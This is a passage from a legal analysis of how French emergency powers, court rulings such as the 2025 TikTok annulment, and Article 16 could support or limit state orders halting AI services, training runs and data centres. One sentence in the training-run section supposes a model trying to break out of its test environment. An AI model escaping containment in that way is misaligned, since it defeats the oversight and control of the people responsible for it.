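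### The refusals of 2024

The two associations and three individuals filed urgent-liberty applications. In this fast procedure, an administrative judge can suspend a manifestly unlawful attack on a fundamental freedom if the applicant also shows that the matter is urgent. The claimants argued that blocking a whole network was serious enough to be urgent in itself.

On 23 May the urgent-applications judge of the Conseil d'État (2024) rejected this argument and refused to suspend the block. The claimants had shown no particular circumstances that required a decision within days. People in New Caledonia still had every other social network, the press, radio and television. The government had promised to lift the block as soon as the disturbances ended, and said the block had already helped to reduce tensions. Because the matter was not urgent, the judge did not have to decide whether the block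 was lawful.

La Quadrature du Net contrasts this with a 2020 case in which the same court accepted urgency over police drones in Paris. It also points out that TikTok came back more than 24 hours after the state of emergency had ended. The drone comparison is reasonable, but the judge's complaint about missing evidence was specific, and the claimants could have anticipated it. An AI company would probably find it easier to show urgency, since it could produce its financial accounts and statements from customers whose work had stopped.

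The Ligue des droits de l'homme had also raised a priority constitutional question about Article 11 II of the 1955 law, the power over terrorist content. On 24 September the Conseil d'État (2024) refused to refer it because Attal had not used that article. The refusal was hard to avoid, but it has the awkward result that when the government acts without a statute, there is nothing to refer and the Conseil constitutionnel cannot rule on the matter.

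### What the ruling of April 2025 allows

On 1 April 2025 the Conseil d'État annulled the block. It sat as the Assemblée du contentieux, its highest judicial formation, which gives the ruling particular weight as a precedent.

Under the general doctrine set out by the Conseil d'État (2025), particularly grave circumstances can be exceptional if they prevent public authorities from working normally, immediately endanger people's health or access to essential services, or disturb public order. The administration may then take urgent measures if it cannot act under the existing rules and the measures are indispensable in the circumstances at the time. Judges fully review whether these conditions are met, whereas they do not fully review a decision to declare a state of emergency.

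According to the court, declaring a state of emergency in principle gives the government the means to deal with the crisis. The government can still invoke exceptional circumstances, but only if no measure under the 1955 law, another crisis regime or ordinary law would meet the needs of the moment.

The claimants had a strong argument against this. Parliament had considered when a minister could interrupt online services and, in Article 11 II, had limited the power to terrorist content, so a block for any other reason went against its choice. The court replied that the article did not "in principle" prevent a block on other grounds.

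The conditions for blocking a service are tighter than the general test. Because a block restricts free communication, private life and freedom of trade, the administration normally needs a statute to interrupt access. In exceptional circumstances it may do so without one if the interruption is indispensable, but a complete interruption must meet three further conditions:

- It is provisional.
- No technical means is immediately available that would restrict rights less.
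- It lasts no longer than the government needs to find such a means and put it into effect.

Attal's decision met much of this test. The court accepted that the riots were exceptional, that TikTok was likely to make them worse, and that no milder technical means was immediately available. It said he could order a temporary interruption for a fixed period while the government looked, with TikTok if necessary, for a milder measure, such as blocking some of the app's functions.

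The block he actually ordered was total and had no fixed term. It was to last as long as the disorder did, even if a milder measure became possible in the meantime. The court held that this disproportionately restricted free expression and access to information, and annulled the decision.

In the 1918 Heyriès ruling, the court accepted the suspension of the right to see a personnel file until the end of the war, but in 2025 it rejected the blocking of a social network until the end of the riots. Access to a social network matters more to the public, which may explain part of the difference. The court also now expects the government to keep looking for less harmful measures while the crisis continues.

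### Is a court-made power "prescribed by law"?

La Quadrature du Net had raised the more basic objection that no statute provided for this limit on free expression. The European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both allow such limits only if the law provides for them.

The Conseil d'État answered that the doctrine comes from well-established case law, which makes it a sufficiently foreseeable legal basis. heise online's news report *Without a law* criticized the court for dismissing the objection in a few words without specifying the case law. Marie Laur, in Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025), doubted that European judges would call a doctrine well established when the courts had rarely used it since the Second World War. She also noted that France had not notified any departure from the Convention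 under Article 15, which allows departures in an emergency.

The court's answer is more convincing about whether the doctrine existed than about what it allowed. The volcano case and the first lockdown show that the doctrine was still in use, and any French administrative lawyer would have known about it in 2024. But it would have been hard to predict from rulings about personnel files and bars that the Prime Minister could block a social network, especially since Parliament had written a narrower power. The next company to face such an order will find it harder to argue that it was unforeseeable, because the 2025 ruling sets out the conditions. Laur thought the European court might still side with France, since it has often been lenient towards the country over emergency powers.

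Laur's main criticism concerns the separation of powers. Even after Parliament has decided what extra powers an emergency calls for, the government can give itself more, and only the administrative judge can stop it. The judge did not annul the block until ten months after it ended, and the state had to pay €3,000 to each of the three sets of claimants. Laur called the annulment a Pyrrhic victory because future governments can order the same block if they limit its duration.

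This is largely right about the remedy, but it understates the condition on duration. If a milder measure is ready after two days, the government has to lift a total block then, even if the riots continue for a month. An expiry date also forces ministers to decide again, publicly, whether they still need the order.

The law firm Simon Associés criticised the ruling from the opposite side, arguing in *La théorie des circonstances exceptionnelles a-t-elle un avenir ?* that the added conditions are hard to reconcile with keeping order. The firm wondered whether the doctrine would still be of real use to the authorities, and whether the ruling would lead to wider use of the 1955 law. Parliament would have to widen Article 11 II of that law before it could be used more widely for online services.

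### Applying the test to an AI service

In the earlier example of a cyberattack that shuts down hospital systems and card payments, the attack software might get its instructions from a commercial chatbot. These circumstances would very probably be exceptional. The court's list includes immediate danger to people's access to essential services, so the government would not have to argue that a cyberattack is a "calamity", as it might under the 1955 law.

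The government would still have to show that no other power was adequate. Gaps in the statutes would help it do so. The power over terrorist content does not cover help with hacking, and the state's power to neutralise an attack may not extend to a chatbot that the attackers merely consult. But if officials could stop the attack by entering the attackers' machines, as the Defence Code allows, they would have to do that first. Each new statute that gives the state a suitable power leaves fewer cases in which it can rely on the doctrine. The Résilience bill could have this effect if it lets the cybersecurity agency order an AI provider to contain an incident.

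A chatbot open to everyone is plausibly an online public communication service, like TikTok, so the three conditions for a complete interruption would apply. The dispute would then centre on milder measures. Several are technically possible:

| Measure | What it would stop | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off agent tools | The model browsing, running code or acting on other systems through the provider's software | Attackers can connect the model to tools on their own machines |
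| Suspending suspect accounts | The known attackers | They may have other accounts, or stolen ones |
| Limiting new accounts and the number of requests | Large automated attacks | A small group may need few requests |
| Filtering certain questions | Help with a known technique | Users may find another wording |
| Withdrawing one model and leaving the others | Use of the most capable system | An older model may be good enough for the attack |

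A milder measure rules out a complete halt only if it achieves the government's aim. If the provider suspended the attackers' accounts and the attack stopped, a complete halt would no longer be indispensable. If the attackers came back within an hour on stolen accounts, the government could reasonably say that suspending accounts had failed. It might then ask the provider to switch off the tools or withdraw the model before it blocked the whole service.

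Nearly all these measures depend on the provider. An internet access company can block a chatbot's address, but it cannot switch off one function inside the service. The government would therefore need the provider's help to impose anything less than a full block. If the provider cooperated, a full block might be lawful for only a few hours. If a foreign company refused to answer, the government would have no milder means and could more easily defend a longer block, which gives providers a good reason to answer.

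In the American halt of June 2026, Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a new filter and restore general access. A French order that suspended Fable 5 until such a filter was ready might have met the condition on duration. Suspending Mythos 5 for every foreign user would have been harder to justify, because only a few partners had access and the government could have asked Anthropic to check them one by one.

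The ruling does not make clear what happens if the search fails. For example, no filter might work, and the model might be so capable that limiting accounts only slows the attackers down. The government could argue that it still needs time to look, but that argument would get weaker every week, because the block must be provisional and it is hard to justify a search that has no prospect of success. Ministers would then need a statute. They could use the doctrine to cover the days before Parliament votes, but probably not to avoid a vote.

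A careful order would therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps three days. It would list the milder measures the government was exploring with the provider and end early if one of them worked. Attal could have written his order in much the same way.

### When there has been no attack yet

The volcano case suggests that the government can sometimes act before damage occurs. The prefect of Guadeloupe acted before the expected eruption, and the court counted the forecast among the exceptional circumstances. This makes the doctrine of exceptional circumstances a more promising basis than the 1955 law for stopping the developer who is two weeks from finishing a model that could disable power grids.

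The comparison with La Soufrière is limited because the volcano was already behaving abnormally, and anyone nearby could see it. Evidence about an unfinished model would come from tests or intelligence reports, and experts might disagree about what it meant. The 2025 ruling also refers to immediate danger to health and essential services. A model that nobody can yet use poses such a danger only if its release, theft or escape is imminent.

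Two weeks is also long enough to go to Parliament, which passed the emergency laws of November 2015 and March 2020 within days. The developer would argue that the government had time to ask Parliament for the power it needed and chose not to. The government would reply that the test concerns the rules in force on the day of the order, and that none of them fitted. A court might well accept a halt of a few days while Parliament considered a bill, but it would have less reason to accept one that continued after Parliament had rejected the bill.

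### Training runs, data centres and published weights

Stopping a training run takes nothing away from the public, because nobody outside the company is using the model yet. The 2025 ruling's conditions for a complete interruption rest mainly on freedom of communication, so they would not automatically apply. The general test would still apply, so the order would have to be urgent and indispensable, with no existing power available. The developer could rely on freedom of enterprise to challenge it.

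A judge would still consider whether milder measures were available. In the 1969 ruling on examinations, which did not concern online services, the minister lost partly because he could have adapted the examinations instead of cancelling them. For a training run, the government might let the computation continue but forbid release, or require the developer to secure the weights and admit inspectors. Those measures would not be enough if training itself were dangerous, for example because the model was trying to break out of its test environment. The developer could then save a copy and pause, losing time and the use of rented machines but not its work. A judge would probably tolerate such a pause for longer than a block on a service with millions of users.

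Closing a data centre could interrupt the news sites, social networks and hospitals that use it. Although the building is not itself a channel of expression, users of those services could rely on the same freedoms as TikTok's users. The government would have to show that it was impossible to isolate a single tenant's machines. If the operator could do so in an hour, closing the building would fail the test even during a severe crisis.

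If a model's weights have been published, the government could take the obvious narrow measure of ordering a website to remove the file, without restricting the rest of the site. The difficulty is that removal might not do any good. In the first hours after a release, when few people have a copy, an order might be indispensable to stop the file from spreading. A month later, with thousands of copies on private computers and foreign sites, the government would struggle to explain why removing one more was indispensable.

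## What does Article 16 let the President do, and could an AI crisis meet its conditions?

In the gravest crises, Article 16 of the Constitution lets the President make rules that normally need a vote in Parliament. The courts can review little of what the President does under it, whereas ministers who rely on exceptional circumstances must be ready to defend their order in court. Charles de Gaulle used Article 16 for five months in 1961, and no President has used it since.

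### What the text requires

Article 16, as it stands in the Assemblée nationale's *Constitution*, sets two conditions, and a crisis must meet both. There must be a grave and immediate threat to the institutions of the Republic, the independence of the nation, the integrity of its territory or the fulfilment of its international commitments. The crisis must also have interrupted the regular functioning of the "constitutional public authorities". The article does not define this phrase, but the phrase clearly covers the President, the government and Parliament.

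Before invoking Article 16, the President must officially consult the Prime Minister, the presidents of the two chambers and the Conseil constitutionnel, but their advice is not binding. The Conseil must publish a reasoned opinion on whether the crisis meets the conditions, so a President who ignored a negative opinion would do so publicly. The President must then inform the nation in a message. The President can make the decision alone because, unlike a decree declaring a state of emergency, it does not need the Prime Minister's countersignature.

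After that, the President can take whatever measures the circumstances require. Every measure must aim to give the constitutional public authorities the means to do their work again as soon as possible. The President must also consult the Conseil constitutionnel about the measures, but it does not publish these opinions. Parliament meets without having to be summoned, and the President cannot dissolve the Assemblée nationale.

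The state of siege in Article 36 is a different regime. It transfers police powers to the army in a foreign war or an armed insurrection, but does not change who makes the law. According to *La légalité de crise*, no government has declared a state of siege since the present Constitution took effect in 1958.

### The Algiers putsch of 1961

In January 1961, de Gaulle asked voters to approve self-determination for Algeria. *非常措置権発動のための必要条件* (南野 2002) reports that 75% of voters in mainland France and 69% in Algeria said yes. Part of the army and many settlers were bitterly opposed. On the night of 21 April, four retired generals, Challe, Jouhaud, Salan and Zeller, led a rising that seized power in Algiers.

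Chevallier's *L'article 16 de la Constitution Française* (1962) gives the fullest account of what followed and reproduces most of the documents. On 22 April the government declared a state of emergency, and de Gaulle then wrote to the Conseil constitutionnel about Article 16. The Conseil answered on the 23rd. It found that the rebels had locked up the highest civil and military officials in Algeria and a member of the government, were issuing orders that only Parliament or the government could issue, and openly intended to take power in the whole country.

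There was little doubt about the threat, but the interruption was harder to show, because ministers were at work in Paris and Parliament opened its spring session on 25 April. The Conseil instead found that the public authorities could not function "in a regular way", which is easier to prove than an interruption. Chevallier points out that the Conseil did not need to stretch the text, because it could truthfully have found that the authorities' functioning had been interrupted in Algeria. He thought it had chosen the broader wording on purpose.

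De Gaulle addressed the nation that evening and took his first measures the next day. He extended the state of emergency until further notice and raised the normal limit on police custody from five days to fifteen. He also let the authorities intern anyone who took part in or encouraged subversion, and discipline disloyal officers and civil servants more quickly. By September he had issued 16 general decisions. Two created special military courts to try the rebels, and another allowed the government to ban publications that supported them.

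Although the powers were almost unlimited, de Gaulle used them only to deal with the putsch and its consequences. Chevallier checked all 16 decisions and found none on an unrelated subject. De Gaulle tended to use ordinary law where it was enough.

### Why the powers lasted until September

The putsch collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept his Article 16 powers until 29 September. Chevallier called the extension abnormal and wrote that nothing had prevented the institutions from working normally once the rebels surrendered. He suggested several reasons for it but did not find them sufficient. Supporters of French Algeria had turned to terrorism and nearly killed de Gaulle. The Conseil's broad wording allowed a President to say that institutions under constant threat of attack were not functioning regularly. De Gaulle also wanted time to punish the rebels and regain control of the army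 and the police.

Parliament could do little about it. In the spring de Gaulle had told the chambers that they could legislate and question ministers as usual, except on measures taken under Article 16. Their ordinary session ended in July. When they met again in September, they could sit only because Article 16 was in force. They wanted to discuss a crisis in farming, and de Gaulle allowed the debate but said that passing a law would be unconstitutional.

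On 12 September, 72 deputies tabled a motion of no confidence in the government. The Conseil constitutionnel said it had no power to decide whether the motion was admissible. The Assembly's president, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, then rejected it, which meant that Parliament could only debate when it sat outside its normal sessions. He reasoned that the Assembly could not overthrow the government during those sittings because the government could not stake its own survival on a bill then.

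De Gaulle gave up his Article 16 powers four days before Parliament's autumn session was due to open. Chevallier was sure that the unrest in Parliament had influenced him. But in a last decision, de Gaulle kept several measures in force until July 1962, including internment and the ban on publications, and kept the special courts running until Parliament passed a statute on them. Chevallier accepted that the courts had to finish their cases, but he condemned the other extensions because only a statute could impose such restrictions on citizens' rights once the Constitution applied normally again.

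### What the courts can review

People facing trial before one of the new military courts challenged the decision that had created it. The Conseil d'État held on 2 March 1962, in the Rubin de Servens case, that the decision to invoke Article 16 was an "act of government", which no French court reviews (ruling reproduced in part in Guillaumin, *La justiciabilité des actes de l'administration*, 2025). Such acts mostly concern relations between the highest state institutions or with foreign countries. The Conseil d'État therefore could not assess whether de Gaulle had been entitled to use Article 16, or how long he had kept his powers.

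It then considered the military court. Under Article 34 of the Constitution, only statute can create a new type of court or set the rules of criminal procedure. While Article 16 was in force, the President held this legislative power. His decision on the court was therefore a legislative act, which administrative judges cannot review. *La légalité de crise* explains that if the President instead uses Article 16 to make a rule on a matter that the Constitution leaves to decrees, the rule is an administrative act, and the people affected can ask a court to annul it.

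Courts can also review individual orders made under the President's Article 16 decisions. One of de Gaulle's decisions let the state put officers on special leave despite any contrary statute or regulation. According to Massot, the Conseil d'État reviewed such orders in 1964 and held that the decision had not expressly removed an officer's right to respond before being put on leave. It also did not accept that the crisis justified removing that right.

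The distinction would affect how an AI company could challenge a suspension. A general rule suspending a type of AI service would restrict freedom of enterprise and freedom of communication. Restricting those freedoms is a matter for statute, so the company could not ask an administrative court to strike down the rule as disproportionate. If a prefect then applied the rule to a particular data centre, the operator could probably challenge the prefect's order, for example by arguing that the rule did not cover its machines or that nobody had heard its side. It is less clear what would happen if the President named the company in the rule itself. It is also unclear whether a company could raise a priority constitutional question, a procedure that did not exist in 1962, against a legislative act that Parliament had not passed.

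The legal basis the President chooses can therefore decide whether a case gets heard. In October 1962 the Conseil d'État annulled another of de Gaulle's military courts, the day before several men it had sentenced to death were due to be executed. Massot explains that the judges could review this court because de Gaulle had created it under a law approved by referendum, not under Article 16.

A government can also avoid the courts without using Article 16. In October 2024, a defence council chaired by President Macron banned Israeli companies from exhibiting certain military equipment at a trade fair near Paris. In its Guillaumin ruling of March 2025, the Tribunal des conflits, which settles disputes over jurisdiction, held that no French court could review the ban because it was inseparable from France's foreign relations. Lawyers for the state might make the same argument about a foreign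 AI model, though it would be much weaker if the real reason was a domestic emergency.

### The checks added in 2008

The Constitution sets no maximum duration for the powers, as the Università di Bari's *Les pouvoirs exceptionnels définis par l'article 16 de la Constitution* notes. A constitutional reform in July 2008 added two checks. After thirty days, the president of either chamber, sixty deputies or sixty senators can ask the Conseil constitutionnel whether the original conditions still hold. After sixty days, the Conseil must examine this without being asked, and it can do so again at any time afterwards. It must issue a public opinion as quickly as possible.

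In 1961 these dates would have fallen on 23 May and 22 June, when Parliament was sitting normally and the rebels had long since surrendered. The Conseil might still have approved the extension, because it had read the text loosely in April, but it would have had to explain publicly what was still preventing the institutions from working.

The opinions do not bind the President. Chevallier thought it politically impossible for a President to start using Article 16 against a published negative opinion, and continuing to use it against one is probably just as difficult. Parliament could treat such defiance as grounds for removing the President, but neither it nor the Conseil could order the powers to end.

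The checks also cover only the conditions for using Article 16, not the individual measures taken under it. If the crisis were real but the President shut down the wrong AI company, the Conseil could confirm that the conditions still held without ruling on the shutdown. A halt as short as the 18-day American one of June 2026 would end before either check.

### Three AI crises

Whether an AI crisis could meet the conditions depends mostly on how strictly one reads "interrupted". A President would cite the broad wording of 1961, but the government's position is now stricter. *Question écrite n° 136*, submitted by the left-wing deputy Candelier in 2012, asked what measures Article 16 allows and whether it needed reform. The Prime Minister's office replied in July 2016 that any use would remain very exceptional, because the article presupposes that the regular functioning of the public authorities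 has been interrupted.

**A dangerous model under development.** The developer two weeks from finishing a model that could disable power grids might well pose a grave threat. The threat could also be immediate if the security services expected someone to steal the model or release it at once. But the President, the government and Parliament would all be working normally, so Article 16 would not apply, even as it was read in 1961. Its measures must restore institutions that can no longer do their work, and here none would need restoring. The President could object that it makes no sense to wait until an attack has paralysed the state, which is a reasonable argument for giving the government some other preventive power, but not for using Article 16.

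**A large attack on private networks.** Suppose AI agents shut down hospitals, card payments and mobile phone networks across the country. The harm would be far greater than in the first case, and if a foreign state was behind the attack, the President could argue that it threatened the nation's independence. But ministers could still meet and Parliament could still vote. Souveraine.tech, which discusses digital failures in general, argues that Article 16 would not apply even if a public administration lost its own servers, as long as the constitutional institutions still functioned. The failure of private companies' servers would fit the text even less.

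The conclusion could change if the attack continued. After a week without phones, fuel or payments, deputies might be unable to reach Paris and ministers might lose contact with the prefects. The failure of private networks would then matter because the state could not work without them. Until then, the government could declare a state of emergency or rely on exceptional circumstances.

Whether even an attack on ministries and Parliament would interrupt their work, as Article 16 requires, depends largely on the details. If ministries lost their email for three days, ministers could meet in person and sign orders on paper, and deputies could vote by raising their hands. That would be slow and embarrassing, but it would hardly count as an interruption.

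A worse attack could qualify. AI agents might destroy the systems that connect ministers with prefects and the police, then send false orders in ministers' cloned voices that prefects could not tell from genuine ones. If the attack also cut trains and phone lines, Parliament might be unable to assemble enough members to pass an emergency law. The threat to the institutions would be grave and immediate, and neither the government nor Parliament could do its work. The false orders would also resemble what the Conseil constitutionnel described in 1961, when rebels in Algiers usurped the authority of the state and put its representatives out of action.

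The consultations would be difficult but probably not impossible. In 1961 the Prime Minister and the presidents of the two chambers gave their advice orally and informally. If the attack or its consequences killed the President, the president of the Sénat would take over and could also use Article 16. Chevallier considered the more extreme case of a nuclear strike and concluded that a surviving President would have to act without the formalities, under the law of necessity alone.

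A President might also misuse Article 16 in one of the other two cases. No court could annul the decision to invoke it, even if the conditions were plainly not met. The Conseil constitutionnel's opinion, published on the first day, would be the main obstacle.

### What the President could order

In the third crisis, the President could create a rule for suspending AI systems, which French law lacks. Because Article 16 confers legislative power, the rule could override existing statutes and carry criminal penalties. It could cover both online services and data centres. The President could also stop a training run that was improving the attacking system, such as one that trained it on the results of each break-in. If the model's weights had been published, the President could make it a crime to run them in France.

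The purpose clause would limit all these orders. Suspending the model that writes the false orders would help ministers regain control of the administration. Suspending every other powerful model in France, in case someone used one in the same way, would be much harder to justify. Chevallier argued that a President who used Article 16 to settle ordinary problems would be misusing a constitutional power. Using it to set a general policy on AI training, however sensible, would be that kind of misuse, just as using it to set a new farming policy would have been in 1961.

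A halt might also achieve less than other measures. Switching off the model would stop new attacks through that service, but it would not rebuild the ministries' networks. The President might do more good by requisitioning engineers and spare machines, or by letting officials use paper where the law requires an electronic procedure. According to Souveraine.tech, it would be strange to invoke Article 16 just for that last purpose. That objection would be much weaker if the article were already in force because of a real constitutional crisis. If the attackers were running their own copy of the model on machines abroad, an order to a French provider might have no effect, in which case the circumstances would not require it.

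The halt should end when the government and Parliament can work again. In 1961, however, de Gaulle kept several restrictions in force for months after he had given up the Article 16 powers behind them. If a President did the same with an AI halt, the company would have a strong argument, in Chevallier's terms, that only Parliament could prolong it, but it would have difficulty finding a court able to rule on that argument. Parliament could settle the matter by passing a statute, since even de Gaulle's last decision was subject to any later statute.

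### Keep it or repeal it?

In October 1961, de Gaulle called Article 16 the supreme guarantee of the country and the state. He defended it by pointing to June 1940, when the German army overran France and Parliament was, as he put it, scandalously absent. In such a collapse, Article 16 gives the President clear authority to act and entitles Parliament to meet. Chevallier's nuclear example supports de Gaulle, at least indirectly. A President facing the destruction of the state would act whatever the Constitution said, so it is arguably better to have rules for such action, including consultations and a purpose that people can hold the President to.

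In its 2016 answer, the government saw no need for further reform. It relied mainly on the safeguards, citing the Conseil's published opinion and the checks at thirty and sixty days. It is also somewhat reassuring that later Presidents faced riots, terrorist attacks and a pandemic without invoking the article.

The first argument for repeal is that the power is too broad. Candelier complained that the text sets out the conditions and safeguards but never says what the exceptional powers are. The President also decides whether the conditions are met, and the courts cannot review that decision. In 1961 the President had a good reason to invoke the article, but he kept his powers for months after that reason had gone. A less scrupulous President could do more damage in the first thirty days, before anyone can ask the Conseil for a second opinion.

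France also needs Article 16 less than it did in 1958. The doctrine of exceptional circumstances, as the TikTok ruling of April 2025 defined it, overlaps a good deal with the article, and the courts can still review measures taken under the doctrine. In the worst of the three AI crises, ministers could probably use it to disconnect a data centre or suspend a chatbot for a few days. France would need Article 16 mainly to create new criminal offences or special courts if Parliament could not meet for weeks.

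That gap is narrow but real, and an attack on the state's own communications is among the likelier ways it could arise. A more modest reform might do more good than repeal. Chevallier wanted the Conseil constitutionnel to publish its opinions on individual measures as well as its first opinion, and he noted that this would not require amending the Constitution. If a President suspended an AI service under Article 16, a published opinion might be the only independent assessment of the order that the company and its users would see.

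## How would the Conseil d'État review an order to halt AI?

Outside Article 16, a company can bring an order to halt AI before an administrative judge within days. A challenge to a prefect's order starts in the local administrative tribunal, while a challenge to a decree goes straight to the Conseil d'État. Users and associations can also sue if the order affects their interests, as the claimants in the TikTok case did.

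### Four ways to challenge a halt

| Route | What the claimant must show | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent-liberty application | A need for a ruling within days, and a grave and manifestly unlawful attack on a fundamental freedom | 48 hours in principle | Any measure needed to protect the freedom |
| Ordinary suspension | Urgency, and serious doubt that the order is lawful | Usually some weeks | The order has no effect until the court rules on annulment |
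| Annulment | That the order is unlawful | Months or years | The order counts as never having existed |
| Damages | A loss caused by the state, and normally a fault | Often years | Money |

The urgent-liberty application is hard to win because the order must be manifestly unlawful. Suppose a prefect stops a training run under the power to "prescribe any useful measure". Lawyers can reasonably disagree about what that phrase covers, so the order might well be unlawful without being manifestly so. The same disagreement could be enough for an ordinary suspension, which requires only serious doubt about the order's legality. A company would probably file for both. It would also have to ask for annulment, normally within two months of the order, because the judge cannot grant an ordinary suspension without a pending annulment case.

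Urgent rulings can also take longer than the 48-hour limit. In late November 2015 Cédric Domenjoud, an activist under house arrest, filed an urgent-liberty application. The tribunal in Melun ruled on 3 December and the Conseil d'État on 11 December, a day before the house arrest ended. His brother Joël also asked for annulment, filing in mid-December 2015. He lost in February and June 2016, and learned in May 2017 that the Conseil d'État would not hear his last appeal. In the TikTok case, which went directly to the Conseil d'État, annulment took about ten months.

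### Two brothers and a climate summit

Paris hosted the COP21 climate conference from 30 November to 12 December 2015, two weeks after the terrorist attacks. The interior minister received 103 proposals for house arrests to protect the summit. He rejected 76, and the police carried out 12, according to *Affaire Domenjoud c. France* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in a case the Domenjoud brothers later brought. Each brother had to stay in his municipality, report to the police three times a day and remain at home from 8 pm to 6 am.

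The minister did not claim that they were terrorists, but argued that violent protests would tie up police needed against terrorism. His ministry also asked the Tribunal administratif de Melun to limit its review to obvious errors of judgement.

The Conseil d'État (2015) rejected that limit and held that house arrests under the 1955 law were subject to the judge's full review. Eleven days later, the Conseil constitutionnel ruled that the administrative judge must check that the measure is suitable, necessary and proportionate to its purpose. A measure is suitable if it can achieve its aim, so blocking a chatbot would fail this test if the attackers were running a downloaded copy of the model. A measure is necessary if nothing milder would work. It is proportionate if the harm it causes is not excessive for what it achieves, which would be hard to show if a halt disabled hospital software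 to stop a minor fraud.

Both brothers still lost. The evidence against them was *notes blanches*, unsigned intelligence notes from which officials have removed anything that could identify the author or the sources. The notes linked Cédric to a night attack on a radioactive-waste agency's site at Bure, in eastern France, and to plans for violent action at the summit. He disputed this, but he had given the first judge little more than the order, an invitation to a job interview and his CV. The Conseil d'État held that he had not seriously challenged the notes. Since the police were also stretched and the order would end with the summit, it found no manifestly unlawful infringement of his freedom of movement.

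The court found his constitutional objection serious enough to refer to the Conseil constitutionnel, but left the house arrest in force in the meantime. If a company raised a serious constitutional objection to an AI halt, its service could therefore stay offline until the Conseil constitutionnel ruled.

The ruling did help later claimants on urgency. A tribunal had rejected Joël's application within a day because he had not shown that it was urgent. The Conseil d'État overturned this and held that a challenge to house arrest is presumed urgent unless the state can point to special circumstances. The judge in the TikTok case did not presume urgency for a blocked network, and an AI halt is closer to that case than to house arrest. A start-up with one product would find it easier to prove urgency than a large company that could survive ten days offline.

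In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights reached different conclusions about the two brothers. It upheld Cédric's house arrest because the notes described specific acts. The notes on Joël placed him at preparatory meetings and at a protest camp in Bure, but recorded no violence by him. The Conseil d'État had nevertheless found that he took part in the attack on the site, and the Strasbourg court said it had done so by "interpreting and extrapolating" from the notes. On appeal, Joël had answered the notes point by point and produced six witness statements, which the French judges had not seriously considered. The court awarded him €1,500 plus €10,000 in costs, more than eight years after the event.

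One judge dissented. She thought the brothers had posed much the same threat, and pointed out that Joël's case had gone through more French courts than Cédric's. But the extra review does not help much if none of those courts noticed the gap in the evidence.

### What the COVID-19 rulings limited

The next emergency brought far more cases. The Conseil d'État's *Bilan activité 2020* counts more than 900 urgent rulings linked to COVID-19 in a year. The government won most of the disputes.

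On 22 March 2020 the urgent-applications judge refused to order the total lockdown that a doctors' union had requested, but gave the government 48 hours to clarify or reconsider some of the exceptions to the existing lockdown. On 18 May the judge ordered the state to stop using drones to monitor compliance with the lockdown in Paris. The judge accepted that the purpose was legitimate, but the drones could identify people, so the surveillance counted as processing personal data, and no legal text governed it.

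In a separate order the same day, the judge found the complete ban on gatherings in places of worship disproportionate and gave the Prime Minister eight days to change it. The government already allowed gatherings of up to ten people elsewhere. In early November, during the second lockdown, the judge let a new ban on services stand. Three weeks later the government replaced it with a limit of 30 people per service. The judge rejected that as well, because no comparable activity faced such a cap and the limit ignored the size of the building.

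On 23 December 2020 the judge rejected a challenge to the closure of theatres and cinemas. The judge accepted that the closure gravely affected freedom of expression, artistic freedom and freedom of enterprise, and that the risk of infection alone could not justify a general closure when the venues had taken good precautions. But infections were high and a new variant had appeared, so the judge found that the closure was not manifestly unlawful at that time. Restaurants had lost a similar case earlier that month.

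An AI company could cite the worship rulings if the government halted its model but left an equally capable rival online. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that older models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, an argument that a French judge would take seriously. The theatre ruling suggests that a general possibility of misuse would not justify a halt if the provider had good safeguards, but that the same halt might stand during a wave of attacks.

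The freedom the claimant relies on also matters. In its 2021 annual study of emergency regimes, the Conseil d'État observed that personal liberty and collective expression are harder to restrict in an emergency than freedom of enterprise. A chatbot provider could rely on its users' freedom of communication, ideally with some of them as co-claimants. A company training an unreleased model has no users yet, so it would mostly have to rely on freedom of enterprise.

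### Was the court a real check?

The Conseil d'État's 2021 study credits the urgent procedures, above all the urgent-liberty application, with letting administrative judges act as guardians of legality throughout both emergencies. The Strasbourg court's 2023 judgment in the Pagerie case supports this view. It upheld a thirteen-month house arrest and found the procedural safeguards adequate, according to ECHR Case Law's *Curfew and house arrest of an Islamist during state of emergency*. The Conseil d'État had also shown in January 2016 that full review could stop an emergency measure. It asked the interior ministry for more evidence about a man who had supposedly photographed the home of someone under police protection. He said he had been visiting his mother nearby and using his phone. The ministry could not back up its claim, and the judge suspended his house arrest.

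Critics reply that such results were rare and that unsigned notes are very hard to disprove. The human rights commission CNCDH warned about this in February 2016. Joël Domenjoud's case supports the critics, since he did what a claimant is supposed to do and still lost at every level.

The Conseil d'État is also criticised for both advising the government and judging its acts. During the pandemic it examined the government's bills, ordinances and decrees before they took effect, and later judged challenges to some of them. Its review of 2020 presents the advisory work as making the texts more legally secure. Members who advised on a text may not sit in a case about it, so nobody judges their own advice, but it is still awkward for judges to rule that their colleagues advised ministers badly.

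On balance, the court was better at correcting a rule than at testing the facts behind an order against one person. Judges could see from the text of a decree that a limit of 30 people made no sense in a cathedral. They had much more trouble when a dispute was about what an unnamed source had seen. A case about an AI halt could easily depend on facts that are just as hard for judges to test.

The 2021 study is more critical of emergency regimes than of the court. France had spent about half of the previous six years under such a regime, and the study finds that their drawbacks grow the longer they last. It recommends keeping them for sudden major crises that existing tools cannot handle, and using ordinary policy for lasting threats. It proposes that the Constitution require stricter voting rules in Parliament as an emergency goes on, and require the Conseil constitutionnel to review each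 extension automatically. It also proposes a sector-by-sector inventory of the crisis powers the state already has.

The study also reports that officials' fear of prosecution discouraged initiative and led to escalating demands for restrictions. A prefect might face an investigation for failing to stop an AI model that later helped an attacker, but would at worst lose in an administrative court for halting one needlessly. Judges therefore have good reason not to treat a request for a halt as proof of the danger.

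In April 2026, *Amendement n°DN144* (Girard, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2026) proposed that a liaison committee between the Conseil d'État and the Cour de cassation, the highest ordinary court, should sit during every national security alert. The study had already suggested such a committee because the two court systems face similar questions in a crisis. An AI case could quickly raise such questions in both systems if police seized a company's servers in a criminal investigation while a prefect closed the building.

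### Can the state rely on secret model tests?

The state's main evidence for a halt would often be a model evaluation, a set of tests that measure what a model can do. It might come from an intelligence service or INESIA, the institute France set up in 2025 to evaluate AI. The government would have good reasons to keep parts of it secret. A report showing that a model can break into a power company's network might also teach readers how to do it, and test questions lose their value once developers can train models on them.

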